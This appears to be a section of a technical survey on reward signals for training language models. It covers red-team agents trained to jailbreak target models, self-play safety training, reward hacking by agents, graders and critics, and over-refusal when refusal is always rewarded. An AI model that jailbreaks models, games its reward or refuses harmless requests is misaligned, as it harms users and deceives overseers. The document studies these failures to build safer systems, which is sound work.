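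A developer wants an agent to try different ideas, and entropy is a poor measure of this. An agent that chooses evenly among 100 rewordings of one idea has an entropy of $\log 100 \approx 4.6$, while one that chooses evenly among four different ideas, each with a fixed wording, has only $\log 4 \approx 1.4$. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the reward has to distinguish between strategies, which Beutel and colleagues meant their measure of tactics to do.

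### Agents for other aims

Classifiers of offensive or dangerous content are little help in detecting when a target writes malware or recommends software packages that don't exist. The agent in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, from NVIDIA, instead learns from a judge with written criteria, so it can pursue goals for which nobody has built a detector.

A large language model writes the judge's criteria, specific examples of each aim, and ways of presenting the request. Combining the examples with the ways of presenting them produced 36,220 training prompts for the agent. The reward is −0.2 if the program cannot find an attack in the output, 0 if the attack fails, and 1 if it succeeds.

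The researchers trained the agent on 15 aims, mostly kinds of offensive text, and held back six others that involve software. For the held-back aims, they measured success with short programs from garak, an open-source tool for testing language models. The agent had not trained on these aims or this scoring method.

On the training aims, the chosen agent succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 34% for the same model before training. On the held-back aims, it succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 21% before training, and another version of the agent reached 38%. The held-back results are better evidence that the agent had learned something general, because the results on the training aims were judged by the same written criteria as the training reward, though with a larger judge. Some aims had a success rate of zero before and after training because the model that prepared the prompts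 had changed the aim so much that the garak program tested for something else.

Successful attacks were slightly less varied after training. Adding a reward for variety improved both success and variety in some runs but made others collapse. The researchers saw little reward hacking in the main experiment. In earlier trials with a single aim and a garak program as the reward, the agent more often found simple attacks that satisfied the program without achieving the aim. A program that looks for a pattern is exact, but it can accept harmless text that matches the pattern.

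### Redwood's injury classifier

Improving the red-team agent does not by itself change the target model. In August 2021, the AI safety organization Redwood Research began an early attempt to use a classifier to make a model itself safer. The goal was to stop a story-writing model from ever describing an injury.

Redwood first trained a classifier on story continuations that contractors had labeled. The classifier estimated the chance that a continuation involved someone getting hurt, and the story model kept writing continuations until one passed the classifier. In the second step, the classifier's score would become a reward for training the story model. Redwood also wanted people to prefer the filtered continuation to an unfiltered one about half the time, because a model could otherwise avoid injuries by writing stories in which nothing happens.

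Redwood wanted a classifier good enough that nobody could find a prompt with a noticeable chance of producing an injury. People who tried an early public version soon found failures, including passages that implied an injury without describing one. For example, the classifier gave a 0.15% chance of injury to a passage implying that a tyrant's workers had killed the people who resisted her.

The team decided not to count a mistake if the story model also failed to recognize that someone was hurt, but was unsure how to define such cases. The filter discarded passages about injuries without making the story model less likely to write them, so it took extra computation whenever the first attempt failed.

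### A game between agent and target

If the target loses whatever the red-team agent gains, the two are playing a zero-sum game. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use this idea in a method called Self-RedTeam, which they first released in June 2025. With $\pi_A$ for the agent, $\pi_D$ for the target, $x$ for the attack and $y$ for the reply, the game is

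$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_A,\; y \sim \pi_D(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

The critic's score $r$ is −1 for an unsafe reply and between 0 and 1 for a safe one. A plain refusal scores 0 because it is safe but unhelpful. The target is trained to raise the average score, and the agent is trained to lower it.

The game is at a Nash equilibrium when neither side could do better by changing its policy alone. Liu and colleagues prove that the target's replies are then safe for every possible prompt. The proof is by contradiction:

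1. Suppose the equilibrium target gives an unsafe reply to some prompt.
2. The agent could send that prompt every time and hold the average score to −1. Its equilibrium policy must do at least as well, so the score at equilibrium is −1.
3. The target could refuse everything and score at least 0.
4. The target could therefore do better by changing its policy alone, so the game was not at equilibrium.

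The proof treats the target's reply to each prompt as fixed. If the target samples its replies, the same steps show only that its average score is at least 0 on every prompt. A target that scored 1 on nine replies out of ten and −1 on the tenth would average 0.8, so the argument doesn't rule out occasional unsafe replies.

"Safe" here also means safe according to the critic. If a classifier misses some kind of harm, a target at equilibrium can produce that harm in every reply without losing any reward. The agent gets no reward for exposing the mistake, because the critic doesn't count those replies as failures, so fixing the critic is a separate problem.

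The theorem also does not show that training will reach an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues present the theorem as a description of the end point, and their actual training adds rewards that are not part of the zero-sum game.

### Why a target learns to refuse everything

Suppose the target earns 1 for every harmless reply and −1 for every harmful one. A refusal is always harmless, so a target that refuses everything gets the highest possible reward. Answering instead can lower the reward but never raise it. Training on this reward therefore pushes the target toward over-refusal, which means refusing requests it could safely answer.

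Liu and colleagues report that an existing safety method, which trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal state, removed nearly all harmful replies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. But the share of requests the model answered on XSTest, a test made of harmless requests that look dangerous, fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

Self-RedTeam counters over-refusal with a second reward. The target gains points for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses the same number for doing the opposite. If both rewards have a size of 1, the totals are:

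| | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless request | 0 | +2 | 0 |

When half the requests are harmful, a target that refuses everything averages a total reward of 1, while one that refuses only the harmful requests and answers the others safely averages 2. The red-team agent receives the negative of each total, so it can also increase its reward by getting the target to refuse a harmless request.

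The training only works if it includes harmless requests. Liu and colleagues have the red-team agent rewrite harmful requests to disguise them and harmless ones to make them look suspicious. The agent earns an extra reward for preserving the original intent. Otherwise it could turn the harmless requests into harmful ones, and the target would never practice telling them apart.

### One model in both roles

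Liu and colleagues use the same model as agent and target, with different instructions for each role. In either role, the model can write private reasoning before its public text, and the other role never sees that reasoning. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier, determines whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The model then learns from both sides of the exchange through a method related to PPO but without a value function.

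The training program calculates advantages separately for the two roles, so it compares each attack with other attacks and each reply with other replies. If the target's average reward were +1 and the agent's −1, a shared baseline of 0 would give an average reply a positive advantage and an average attack a negative one.

The researchers trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 26,000 starting requests, half of them harmful. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, the attack success rate against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 86.4% to 48.9%. The share of harmless XSTest requests that the Qwen model answered rose slightly, from 94.8% to 96.0%. The WildJailbreak success rate fell more for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, from 67.5% to 21.4%, but that model became worse at following general instructions.

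Training against an attacker that kept changing made the target safer than training on a fixed set of attacks. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, self-play reduced the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 74.2% to 37.2%, while training the target alone on fixed attacks reduced it to 50.5%. Both versions also included supervised fine-tuning on ordinary conversations to preserve the quality of the model's answers. Self-play without this fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate further, to 27.2%, but the model's win rate against GPT-4o on a general instruction test dropped from 36.9% to 21.0%. With the fine-tuning, the win rate was 38.1%.

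Private reasoning helped the Llama model avoid over-refusal. With it, the model answered 93.6% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, compared with 52.8% for a version trained without it. The effect on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was small.

Self-play also produced more varied attacks. When the target stayed fixed, GPT-4o classified 86.3% of the agent's attacks as the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. However, training stopped after 200 steps, so the attacks might still have become repetitive later, as *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* found with changing targets.

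The trained models also did better against outside attack methods scored by other judges, so the gains don't seem to come only from flaws in WildGuard. But the models remained far from safe. An attack system that plans over several turns still succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter model 66% of the time, down from 76%.

### Two models in alternation

Bullwinkel and colleagues train the agent and the target as separate models with GRPO. The agent learns for ten steps while the target stays frozen, and then they swap. GPT-4.1 serves as the judge and marks each reply from 0 to 10 on three scales: $a$ for how well it fits the harmful request, $c$ for how harmful its content is, and $d$ for how detailed it is. The attack score is

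$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{a(c+d)}{200}$$

Marks of 8, 6 and 4 give a score of $8 \times 10 / 200 = 0.4$. The highest possible score is 1, and $a = 0$ gives 0 whatever the other marks are.

Multiplying by $a$ stops high marks on the other scales from making up for an irrelevant reply. If the score were the sum of the marks divided by 30, a harmful and detailed reply on the wrong subject, with marks of 0, 10 and 10, would earn 0.67. The agent could then learn to ignore its goal and provoke whatever harmful text was easiest to get. Beutel and colleagues' average of two scores has this weakness, since a reply that scores highly on the moderation classifier but misses the goal can still earn up to half the reward.

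The other two marks, for harm and detail, are added together, so either one is enough for a partial success. A reply that fits the request, contains nothing harmful and is detailed, with marks of 10, 0 and 10, scores 0.5.

The target earns $1 - \mathcal{A}$ on harmful requests, so a refusal, which has $a = 0$, earns the full reward of 1. On harmless requests, it earns a helpfulness score:

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{a \cdot d}{100}$$

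For harmless requests, which make up half of each batch, a refusal earns 0, while a relevant and detailed answer with marks of 9 and 8 earns 0.72. A target that refuses everything therefore averages 0.5, and one that refuses only the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones this well averages 0.86. The target also gets no reward for replying to an English request largely in a non-Latin script, which might otherwise confuse the judge.

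The agent trains alone before the target starts learning. If both start untrained, the target soon dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. Once nearly every attack fails, the scores in a group are almost identical, so GRPO gives the agent little training signal. The agent also earns a reward for the quality of its attacks, including whether they stay faithful to the goal, so its total reward is no longer the exact negative of the target's.

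Training made the agents much more successful. Against GPT-4.1, a trained 14-billion-parameter agent that could react to the target's replies over several turns succeeded on 91% of the goals in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The same model with the same instructions but no training succeeded on 60%. Models whose safety training had been removed scored below 60%, so willingness to write attacks was not enough to make them succeed.

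The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the target and compared the result with Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, a 2025 method that trains two models on preferences between outputs. The first three columns give the share of attacks that succeeded (lower is better). DAN is a collection of attacks that users shared online. The last two columns give the share of harmless requests that the target answered.

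| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | XSTest, harmless | WildJailbreak, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% | 99.2% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% | 98.4% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% | 94.4% |
| Alternating, 7B agent | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Alternating, 14B agent | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% | 88.8% |

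Training against the larger agent made the target safer but also made it refuse more harmless requests, especially on WildJailbreak. This may be because the harmless requests in training were plain, whereas the agent in Self-RedTeam rewrites some of them to look suspicious. AdvGame was the safest overall and refused the most on XSTest.

The comparison with Self-RedTeam is less certain than it looks in the table. Bullwinkel and colleagues took the figures for both rival methods from the AdvGame researchers, who measured 82.8% on XSTest for Self-RedTeam. Liu and colleagues reported 96.0% for their own model of the same size. By that figure, alternating training has no advantage over self-play on XSTest.

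Bullwinkel and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time and ran each version three times. Without the agent's early training, the average success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 32.1%. But the standard deviation across those three runs was 16.9 points, so the size of the benefit is unclear. Switching between the models after every step instead of every ten made little difference on this test.

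The target improved least on DAN, whose attacks are unlike those the agent wrote. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that this happened because the agent used a narrow range of strategies. They stopped training once the attack score leveled off, because further training risked fitting the target to those few strategies. A target can learn only from the attacks used in training, so an agent that repeats the same strategies also limits how safe the target can become.

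## Rewarding quality instead of the absence of harm

Bullwinkel and colleagues already rewarded the target model for helpful answers to harmless requests. The same reinforcement learning update works whether the score measures harm, helpfulness, accuracy, style or skill at a game.

In *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026), the critic is a 32-billion-parameter model that reads a principle written in plain words along with the policy's answer. The researchers used a principle about helpfulness, though the same program would have been safety training if the principle had been about harm. They converted the difference between the critic's scores for "Yes" and "No" into a reward between 0 and 1, and used PPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on it. The Qwen model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 2.8% to 7.5%, as scored by a model from the GPT-6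 family.

### Passing a check and being better

Many faults have a clear threshold. A reply either contains a phone number or doesn't, and code either passes its tests or fails. Some faults are less clear, as Redwood found with implied injuries, but a developer can usually settle on a rule. Good writing has no such threshold, because one accurate summary can be better than another, and a still better one may exist.

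A harm classifier gives eight harmless replies nearly the same score, but a critic that compares them can still rank one above the others. The policy can therefore keep improving after it stops making obvious mistakes, as long as the ranking is right.

Breaking quality into smaller questions can make it easier to score. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of criteria. "Atomic" criteria check whether an answer does something, such as state a dose. "Analytic" criteria grade how well it does on separate dimensions, such as clarity on a scale from 1 to 5.

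### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic set out to solve several problems, including over-refusal. An earlier Anthropic assistant trained on human feedback often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The crowdworkers who labeled its replies had rewarded evasive ones.

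The new method replaced human labels for harm with a list of about ten written principles, the "constitution":

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers requests that people wrote to provoke harmful replies.
2. The model writes a critique of its answer according to one of the principles, then a revised answer. It repeats this several times with principles drawn at random.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on the revised answers produces the starting policy.
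4. This policy writes two replies to each harmful request, and a language model chooses the better one according to a principle.
5. The developers train a reward model on these choices, mixed with human comparisons of helpfulness, and use it as the critic for reinforcement learning.

The critiques in the second step provide no reward, but they make the desired behavior common enough for reinforcement learning to find it.

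In a comparison of 52-billion-parameter models, crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than assistants trained entirely on human feedback. The comparison somewhat favored the new method, because crowdworkers were instructed to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies.

Constitutional AI moved only partway from rewarding the absence of harm to rewarding quality. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the constitution's aim as a system that is helpful, honest and harmless, but in the 2022 experiment the language model judged only harm, and people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

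### Models that mark their own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a model's own judgments to rate the quality of ordinary answers. They first fine-tuned Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading.

In each round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt. It then scored each answer out of five, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Because the scores varied between attempts, the researchers averaged three for each answer. They paired the best answer with the worst, discarded pairs with equal scores, and used DPO to train the next version of the model on the remaining pairs. That version then wrote and scored the answers in the next round.

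On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following with GPT-4 as judge, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% after the initial fine-tuning to 15.4% after one round of self-reward and 20.4% after two. The model also became better at ranking answers the way people did.

The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the training mainly helped it use knowledge it already had. One would expect this if recognizing a correct solution were about as hard for the model as writing one. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tried to address the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge individual steps.

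### A critic trained on the policy's answers

A larger critic can recognize mistakes that the policy cannot. In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues trained such a critic at Meta and called the approach "LM-as-RM" (language model as reward model). The work is also part of *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026). In this report's terms, the critic is a judge because it writes out its reasoning before giving a score.

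The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and the critic was based on Qwen3-32B, which is almost 20 times as large. For the critic's training, the policy wrote 16 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems, and a still larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, labeled each answer right or wrong. The critic earned a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the label and 0 when it didn't.

The researchers then used the critic, which did not see the correct answers, to train the policy on 3,000 problems whose answers are hard for a program to check. The table compares this critic with others used in the same training. The mathematics column averages scores on five competition tests. The policy had not trained on physics.

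| Critic | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| None (the policy before training) | 35.2% | 15.6% |
| Skywork, a general reward model, 8B | 36.0% | 16.9% |
| AceMath, a mathematics reward model, 7B | 36.1% | 16.2% |
| Prompted judge, Qwen3-1.7B | 38.8% | 17.8% |
| Prompted judge, GPT-OSS-120B | 41.3% | 16.4% |
| Prompted judge, Qwen3-32B | 41.9% | 16.5% |
| Trained judge, Qwen3-32B | 43.4% | 18.8% |

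The reward models barely helped, although Skywork led a public benchmark for reward models. Even the smallest judge did better than either reward model, so size alone doesn't explain this. However, a judge based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did no better than the reward models, so writing out reasoning isn't enough on its own.

Most of the improvement in mathematics came from using a capable judge. Training the judge added only 1.5 percentage points, although it raised the judge's own accuracy from 70% to 81%. Some of that accuracy may come from knowledge the judge learned from GPT-OSS-120B, which supplied the labels.

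Training did not improve the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter critic, which stayed at about 57%, and the policy trained with it did slightly worse than one trained with the same model when it was only prompted. Large critics trained on other models' answers got better at judging those answers, but this improvement did not carry over to training the policy. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the critic needs to be more capable than the policy and to be trained on the policy's own answers.

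Qwen3-1.7B still gained 3.6 points in mathematics when it served as its own judge, whereas Llama 2 had gained nothing in 2024. One likely reason is that Qwen3's developers had already trained it to reason with reinforcement learning.

For ordinary conversation, where there is no single correct answer, the researchers had the judge compare pairs of answers. It judged each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first answer. Comparing all 28 pairs of eight answers this way takes 56 judgments, while comparing one randomly chosen answer with the other seven takes only 14. Training with Qwen3-1.7B as both policy and judge raised the policy's AlpacaEval win rate from 39.2% to 49.2%, compared with 47.2% when the Skywork reward model replaced the judge. On creative writing, an older reward model did slightly better than the judge.

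### Rewards from written rubrics

A judge that gives one overall mark has to decide what matters in each answer. A rubric is an explicit list of criteria that settles this in advance. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, wrote a separate rubric for every training prompt, using a language model that could see a reference answer. If $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

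$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives a total of 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria weighted 1.0 each, three important ones weighted 0.7 each, one optional one weighted 0.3 and one pitfall weighted 0.9, for a total weight of 5.3.

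Suppose an answer applies the formula (1.0), uses the patient's data (0.7) and notes that the condition is severe (0.3), but recommends the full amount at once, which could hurt the patient. If it meets no other criteria, it still earns $2.0/5.3 \approx 0.38$ of the maximum reward, because success on minor points can partly offset a serious mistake in a weighted sum.

Giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10 worked better overall than adding up the weights. In both versions, the policy was Qwen2.5-7B, the judge was GPT-4o mini, and training used GRPO.

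One experiment compared several sources of guidance on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. It used 3,500 prompts for training and 1,000 for testing. In the results below, the judge gave each response a single score from 1 to 10.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge with no guidance | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
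| Judge with a rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge with a rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Judge with a rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone gave most of the improvement over an unguided judge, and turning it into a rubric added another 4.2 points. Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers did about as well as rubrics written by people. This could save expensive expert time, although somebody still has to supply the reference answers.

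In the main experiments, with about 20,000 prompts in each field, the method beat an unguided judge by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond result is more independent evidence because each answer is either right or wrong. HealthBench itself uses rubrics, and GPT-4o mini marked the answers in both training and testing.

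Rubrics written for each question did better than a fixed list for every prompt, with items such as "the response is concise". The weights seemed to matter little, since removing the category labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8% in one test. Rubrics also made the choice of judge less important. Across judges of different sizes, the trained policies scored between 0.250 and 0.279 with rubrics and between 0.220 and 0.254 without them.

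### Proofs graded by a model

Mathematical proofs are hard to reward with a program because most don't end in a number to compare with an answer key. Even when a problem has a numerical answer, a model can reach it by faulty reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to grade proofs and used its grades to reward a model that writes them.

The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs and had mathematicians grade a sample of model-written attempts. A complete proof received 1, a sound proof with small gaps 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. They then used reinforcement learning to train the grader to describe a proof's errors and predict its grade, with a reward of $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ is the predicted grade and $s$ is the mathematician's.

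The grader could earn this reward on a bad proof by predicting the right grade, even if the errors it reported weren't real. The researchers therefore trained another model to check whether the reported errors were real and justified the grade, and multiplied the grader's reward by that model's score. The checking model's average quality score for the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades were no less accurate.

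The policy writes a proof and then an assessment of it. If $R_Y$ is the grader's score for the proof and $R_Z$ is the score for the assessment, the reward for a correctly formatted output is

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z$$

$R_Z$ depends on how close the policy's own grade is to the grader's and on whether the errors it reports are real. Assuming the reported errors pass that second check in full, the rewards are:

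| Proof | Policy admits the flaws | Policy claims the proof is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | – | 1.00 |
| Small gaps | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Fatal flaw | 0.24 | 0 |

The policy always gets more reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and still more for fixing it. Before this change, the policy tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the grader easily found mistakes in them.

As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the grader needed new training examples. The researchers ran the grader many times on each new proof and kept the errors that repeated checks confirmed. In the last two rounds of training, automatic grades from this process replaced all of the mathematicians' grades.

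Mathematicians assessed the final model's competition proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. These results took a great deal of computation after training, because for each problem the model started with 64 proofs, graded each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues don't report what the same search would have achieved without the trained grader, so we can't tell from the scores how much the reward contributed.

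The model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of 91 high-school competition-level problems, with one attempt at a time. However, DeepSeek's own grader marked those proofs, and the model had been trained to score well with that grader, so the mathematicians' assessments are better evidence.

### Rewards for a learner that doesn't write text

A language model can also supply rewards to a policy that isn't a language model. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) compared this with letting a language model choose the actions itself. The tasks were operating web pages, playing the word game Wordle, playing the dungeon game NetHack, and controlling a simulated robot arm.

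In the direct version, GPT-4o chose each action, given example solutions and instructions to reason and correct itself. In the indirect version, a smaller model repeatedly chose which of two situations showed more progress toward the goal. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then used it to train a separate agent by reinforcement learning. The agent received no reward from the task itself.

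The indirect version did well on all four tasks. GPT-4o matched it only on web pages, where the actions are closest to ordinary language. The comparison is not quite even, because the separate agent practiced the tasks and GPT-4o did not. But with similar amounts of computation and practice, fine-tuning a language model to act was reportedly much less efficient than using one to provide rewards.

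The researchers suggest that language models often don't understand what actions do in an unfamiliar environment. A model did fairly poorly when asked to pick the real result of an action from two options, or the action that led to a given result. But a model can judge progress without this knowledge. For example, it can recognize that a robot arm is closer to an object without knowing which motor command moved it there. This doesn't explain the weak results on Wordle, where the researchers think other factors played a part.

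How the reward was produced also mattered. Klissarov and colleagues tried asking the model for a number, having it write a program to calculate the reward, measuring the similarity between a situation and a description of the goal, and asking the model to compare situations. Only the comparisons worked on every task.

The learned rewards also gave the agent feedback on its progress before it reached the goal. In a simple game with a locked door, the reward model gave high scores for picking up the key and opening the door, so the agent could learn from those steps instead of waiting until the end. As the earlier key-collecting example showed, the same kind of reward can also lead a policy to value the key more than the goal.

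### When a program is enough

If a program can check everything the developer cares about, a learned critic adds little. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) bases the reward only on a program that compares the policy's answer with the known one. The same answer therefore always gets the same score, and that score agrees with the final test. A policy may learn to impress a judge without being right, but its wording can't affect a program that only compares two numbers. This approach suits arithmetic and code with thorough unit tests.

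Gunjal and colleagues point out that an exact check is a rubric with a single criterion. The choice between a program and a judge therefore depends on whether a program can test the criteria that matter. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), researchers have turned to rubrics to train models on tasks without a verifiable answer.

In mathematics, Whitehouse and colleagues compared rewards from a program that checks final answers with rewards from their trained judge, giving both the correct answers. On problems that were easy to check, the policy reached 39.6% with the program and 40.9% with the judge. On problems with answers such as equations, which can take many equivalent forms, it reached only 35.7% with the program, barely above its starting 35.2%, but 43.2% with the judge.

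The gain of 1.3 points on easy problems is small for the compute required. Training the 32-billion-parameter judge took 128 high-end GPUs, and running it added computation to every update of a policy one-twentieth its size. The gain of 7.5 points on hard problems is a much better reason to use a judge. A judge is also warranted for proofs, medical explanations and open-ended writing, provided it can tell better answers from worse.

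### Better oversight and stronger systems

Most of the gains from these critics are in capability, such as solving harder mathematics problems or following instructions more successfully. Some researchers developed such methods for safety, to help people supervise systems they can't fully check. In the 2022 interview, Filan suggested to Irving that this work might be close to ordinary capabilities research and might make the problem worse.

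Irving mostly agreed that the worry was relevant. People can give only limited feedback, and only on what they can understand. A method that gets strong behavior from such weak signals will also make AI systems more capable, whatever its developers intended.

Irving's defence was that people's understanding and oversight of AI systems should keep pace with the systems' abilities. A future model might base an answer on more documents than anyone could read, and people would then need help finding the part of its reasoning most worth checking. He thought safety required both getting models to explain themselves honestly and making the process work despite human mistakes. He saw no way to make the process tolerate those mistakes without some gain in capabilities, and he accepted the risk of bringing very powerful AI sooner.

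One objection is that developers can take the gain in capabilities without using the method for oversight. Whitehouse and colleagues' judge gives written reasons for every score, and a person could read them, but the training uses only the scores. Bai and colleagues warned that automating supervision could make decisions harder to see. They added that automated supervision would work only if the supervising model became more capable along with the model it supervised and stayed aligned with people's goals. Irving treated the net effect as an open question and gave no measurement of it.

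The defence is more convincing when training rewards a system for making its work easier for people to check. DeepSeekMath-V2 was rewarded partly for assessing its own proofs honestly, and when it couldn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof. A mathematician would find such proofs easier to check than ones that confidently make false claims. Rewarding a model for winning more comparisons on general instructions doesn't in itself make its work easier to check.

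## Critics that learn to find faults

The judges and rubrics used to reward quality mostly apply a standard that stays fixed while the policy changes. An adversarial critic, by contrast, is a model trained to get better at finding faults. It receives a prompt and a finished output and searches for what could be wrong with that output, whereas a red-team agent searches for inputs that might make a target fail.

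A model rewarded for every fault it reported would soon report faults in perfect work. Training an adversarial critic therefore requires a way to tell real faults from invented ones, and the methods differ mainly in how they do this.

### Checking only the weakest claim

In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write short biographies with few false statements. An eight-sentence biography contained about 30 separate facts, so checking every fact in every biography the model writes takes many lookups. Computer programs can't be fully checked, because nobody can run a program on every input. The RLAC method, first released in November 2025, checks only the few claims that a critic picks as most likely to be wrong.

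Let $C(x)$ be the set of requirements for a prompt $x$, and let $R(x,y,c)$ be 1 if the output $y$ meets requirement $c$ and 0 if it doesn't. An output is fully correct only if it meets every requirement. Since each $R$ is 0 or 1, the product of them all equals the smallest:

$$\prod_{c \in C(x)} R(x,y,c) = \min_{c \in C(x)} R(x,y,c)$$

If 29 of 30 facts are true, their average is 0.97 but the minimum is 0. A single check is enough to establish that minimum, as long as it falls on the false fact. The full checklist is needed only to find that fact, and a critic can learn to find it instead. With $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_C$ for the critic, training becomes a game:

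$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi_C}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x),\; c \sim \pi_C(\cdot \mid x,y)}\left[R(x,y,c)\right]$$

If the critic always finds a violated requirement when there is one, the best policy is the same as with the full checklist.

With a reliable validator, a weak critic makes this reward too lenient but never too strict, because a biography without false facts passes no matter what the critic picks. If 6 of a biography's 30 facts are false, a critic that picks facts at random gives it an expected reward of 0.8, the share of true facts. As the critic gets better at finding the false ones, the expected reward falls toward 0.

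Checklists can also count the same fact several times. In an example from Wu and colleagues, one sentence about a Hong Kong singer and actor splits into seven "facts", six of which largely repeat each other. An average over all the facts gives that sentence extra weight.

### How RLAC trains both models

1. The policy writes several outputs for each prompt, ten for each biography and eight for each programming problem.
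2. The critic reads an output and names a requirement that it probably violates. This may be a false statement in a biography or an input on which a program will fail.
3. A validator checks that one claim. If the fault is real, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0. If the fault isn't real, the critic earns 0 and the policy 1.
4. DPO makes the policy more likely to write the outputs that passed and less likely to write those that failed. It trains the critic in the same way, on claims that the validator confirmed and claims that it rejected.

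The fault-finding model doesn't output a score, so strictly it is only a critic in combination with the validator.

For biographies, the validator first checks that the sentence the critic points to contains the disputed claim. Without this step, the critic could earn rewards by attributing false statements to the policy that it never made. The validator then compares the claim with Wikipedia. For code, it runs the critic's test input on the policy's program and on a reference solution, and counts any difference in their results as a fault. The researchers generated the reference solutions with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, one of the models they trained as a policy. They kept only the solutions that passed the dataset's own tests, so this validator is good but not perfect. Using reference solutions from GPT-4o led to almost the same average score.

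One programming problem was to write a function that manages a drawing canvas. The policy's program made a new blank canvas whenever it had to resize one, which erased the drawing. Before training, the critic proposed a test with an empty canvas, which cannot reveal the error. After training, it proposed enlarging a canvas that already had something on it.

### Biographies and code

The table shows test results for Qwen3-8B writing eight-sentence biographies of 50 people. FactScore is the share of a biography's facts that Wikipedia supports, and the last column gives the number of facts checked during training.

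| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Reward model (ArmoRM) | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Checking every fact (FactTune-FS) | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC matched the full checklist with less than a fifth of the checks. It needs fewer because it checks four claims in each biography instead of about 30. With 120 people in the training set and ten biographies of each, a round takes 4,800 checks, and 16 rounds take 76,800. This count leaves out the computation needed to run and train the critic, so the total reduction in computation depends on how much each check uses.

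At first the policy got slightly worse, with a FactScore of 0.641, because the untrained critic picked out trivial errors or disputed true statements. In three repeated runs with the smaller Qwen3-4B, RLAC averaged 0.831 and the full checklist averaged 0.793. RLAC also scored slightly higher on descriptions of medical conditions, with 0.955 against 0.945.

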